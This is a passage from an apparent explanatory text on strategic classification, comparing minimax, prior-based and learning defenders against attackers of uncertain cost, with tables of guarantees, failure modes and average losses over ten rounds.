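| Guarantee | close to the smallest possible worst-case loss over the set | close to the best average loss over the types | a limit on total mistakes, or an average loss close to that of the best fixed classifier |
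| Failure | true cost outside the set, or a set so wide that no detector works | a missing type or wrong payoffs | attackers who mislead the defender, or people who don't respond optimally |

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that learning methods offer no guarantee for any single round, which makes them unsuitable where one bad deployment would be unacceptable, such as in environmental conservation. The objection matters less for a spam filter, which can recover from a bad day, than for a lender that might lose $30,000 in a day.

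Suppose all attackers in the one-score game have the same cost per point, which the defender thinks is either 1.5 or 2. The minimax defender picks a threshold of 7.33. A defender who gives 1.5 a 10 percent probability picks 8. A defender who learns starts at 8, lowers the threshold to 7.33 if attackers evade it, and switches the detector off if they evade that too. The table compares their average losses over ten rounds, including the case where the true cost is 1, which none of them foresaw.

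| Defender | True cost 1.5 | True cost 2 | True cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows the cost | 0.24F | 0.18F | 0.30F |
| minimax | 0.24F | 0.24F | 0.54F |
| prior | 0.48F | 0.18F | 0.48F |
| learns from honest reactions | 0.26F | 0.18F | 0.34F |

Learning does best overall, partly because the game is so simple that the defender can tell after one round whether a threshold works. If attackers with a cost of 1.5 hold back for three rounds and the defender then stops watching, the learner's average loss rises from 0.26F to 0.39F.

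The minimax threshold of 7.33 is safe, but the defender can't learn the attackers' cost by using it, because attackers don't alter their items whether their cost is 1.5 or 2. Trying a threshold of 8 for one round loses an extra 0.24F if the cost is 1.5. If the cost is 2, the defender can keep the threshold at 8 and save 0.06F in that round and every later one.
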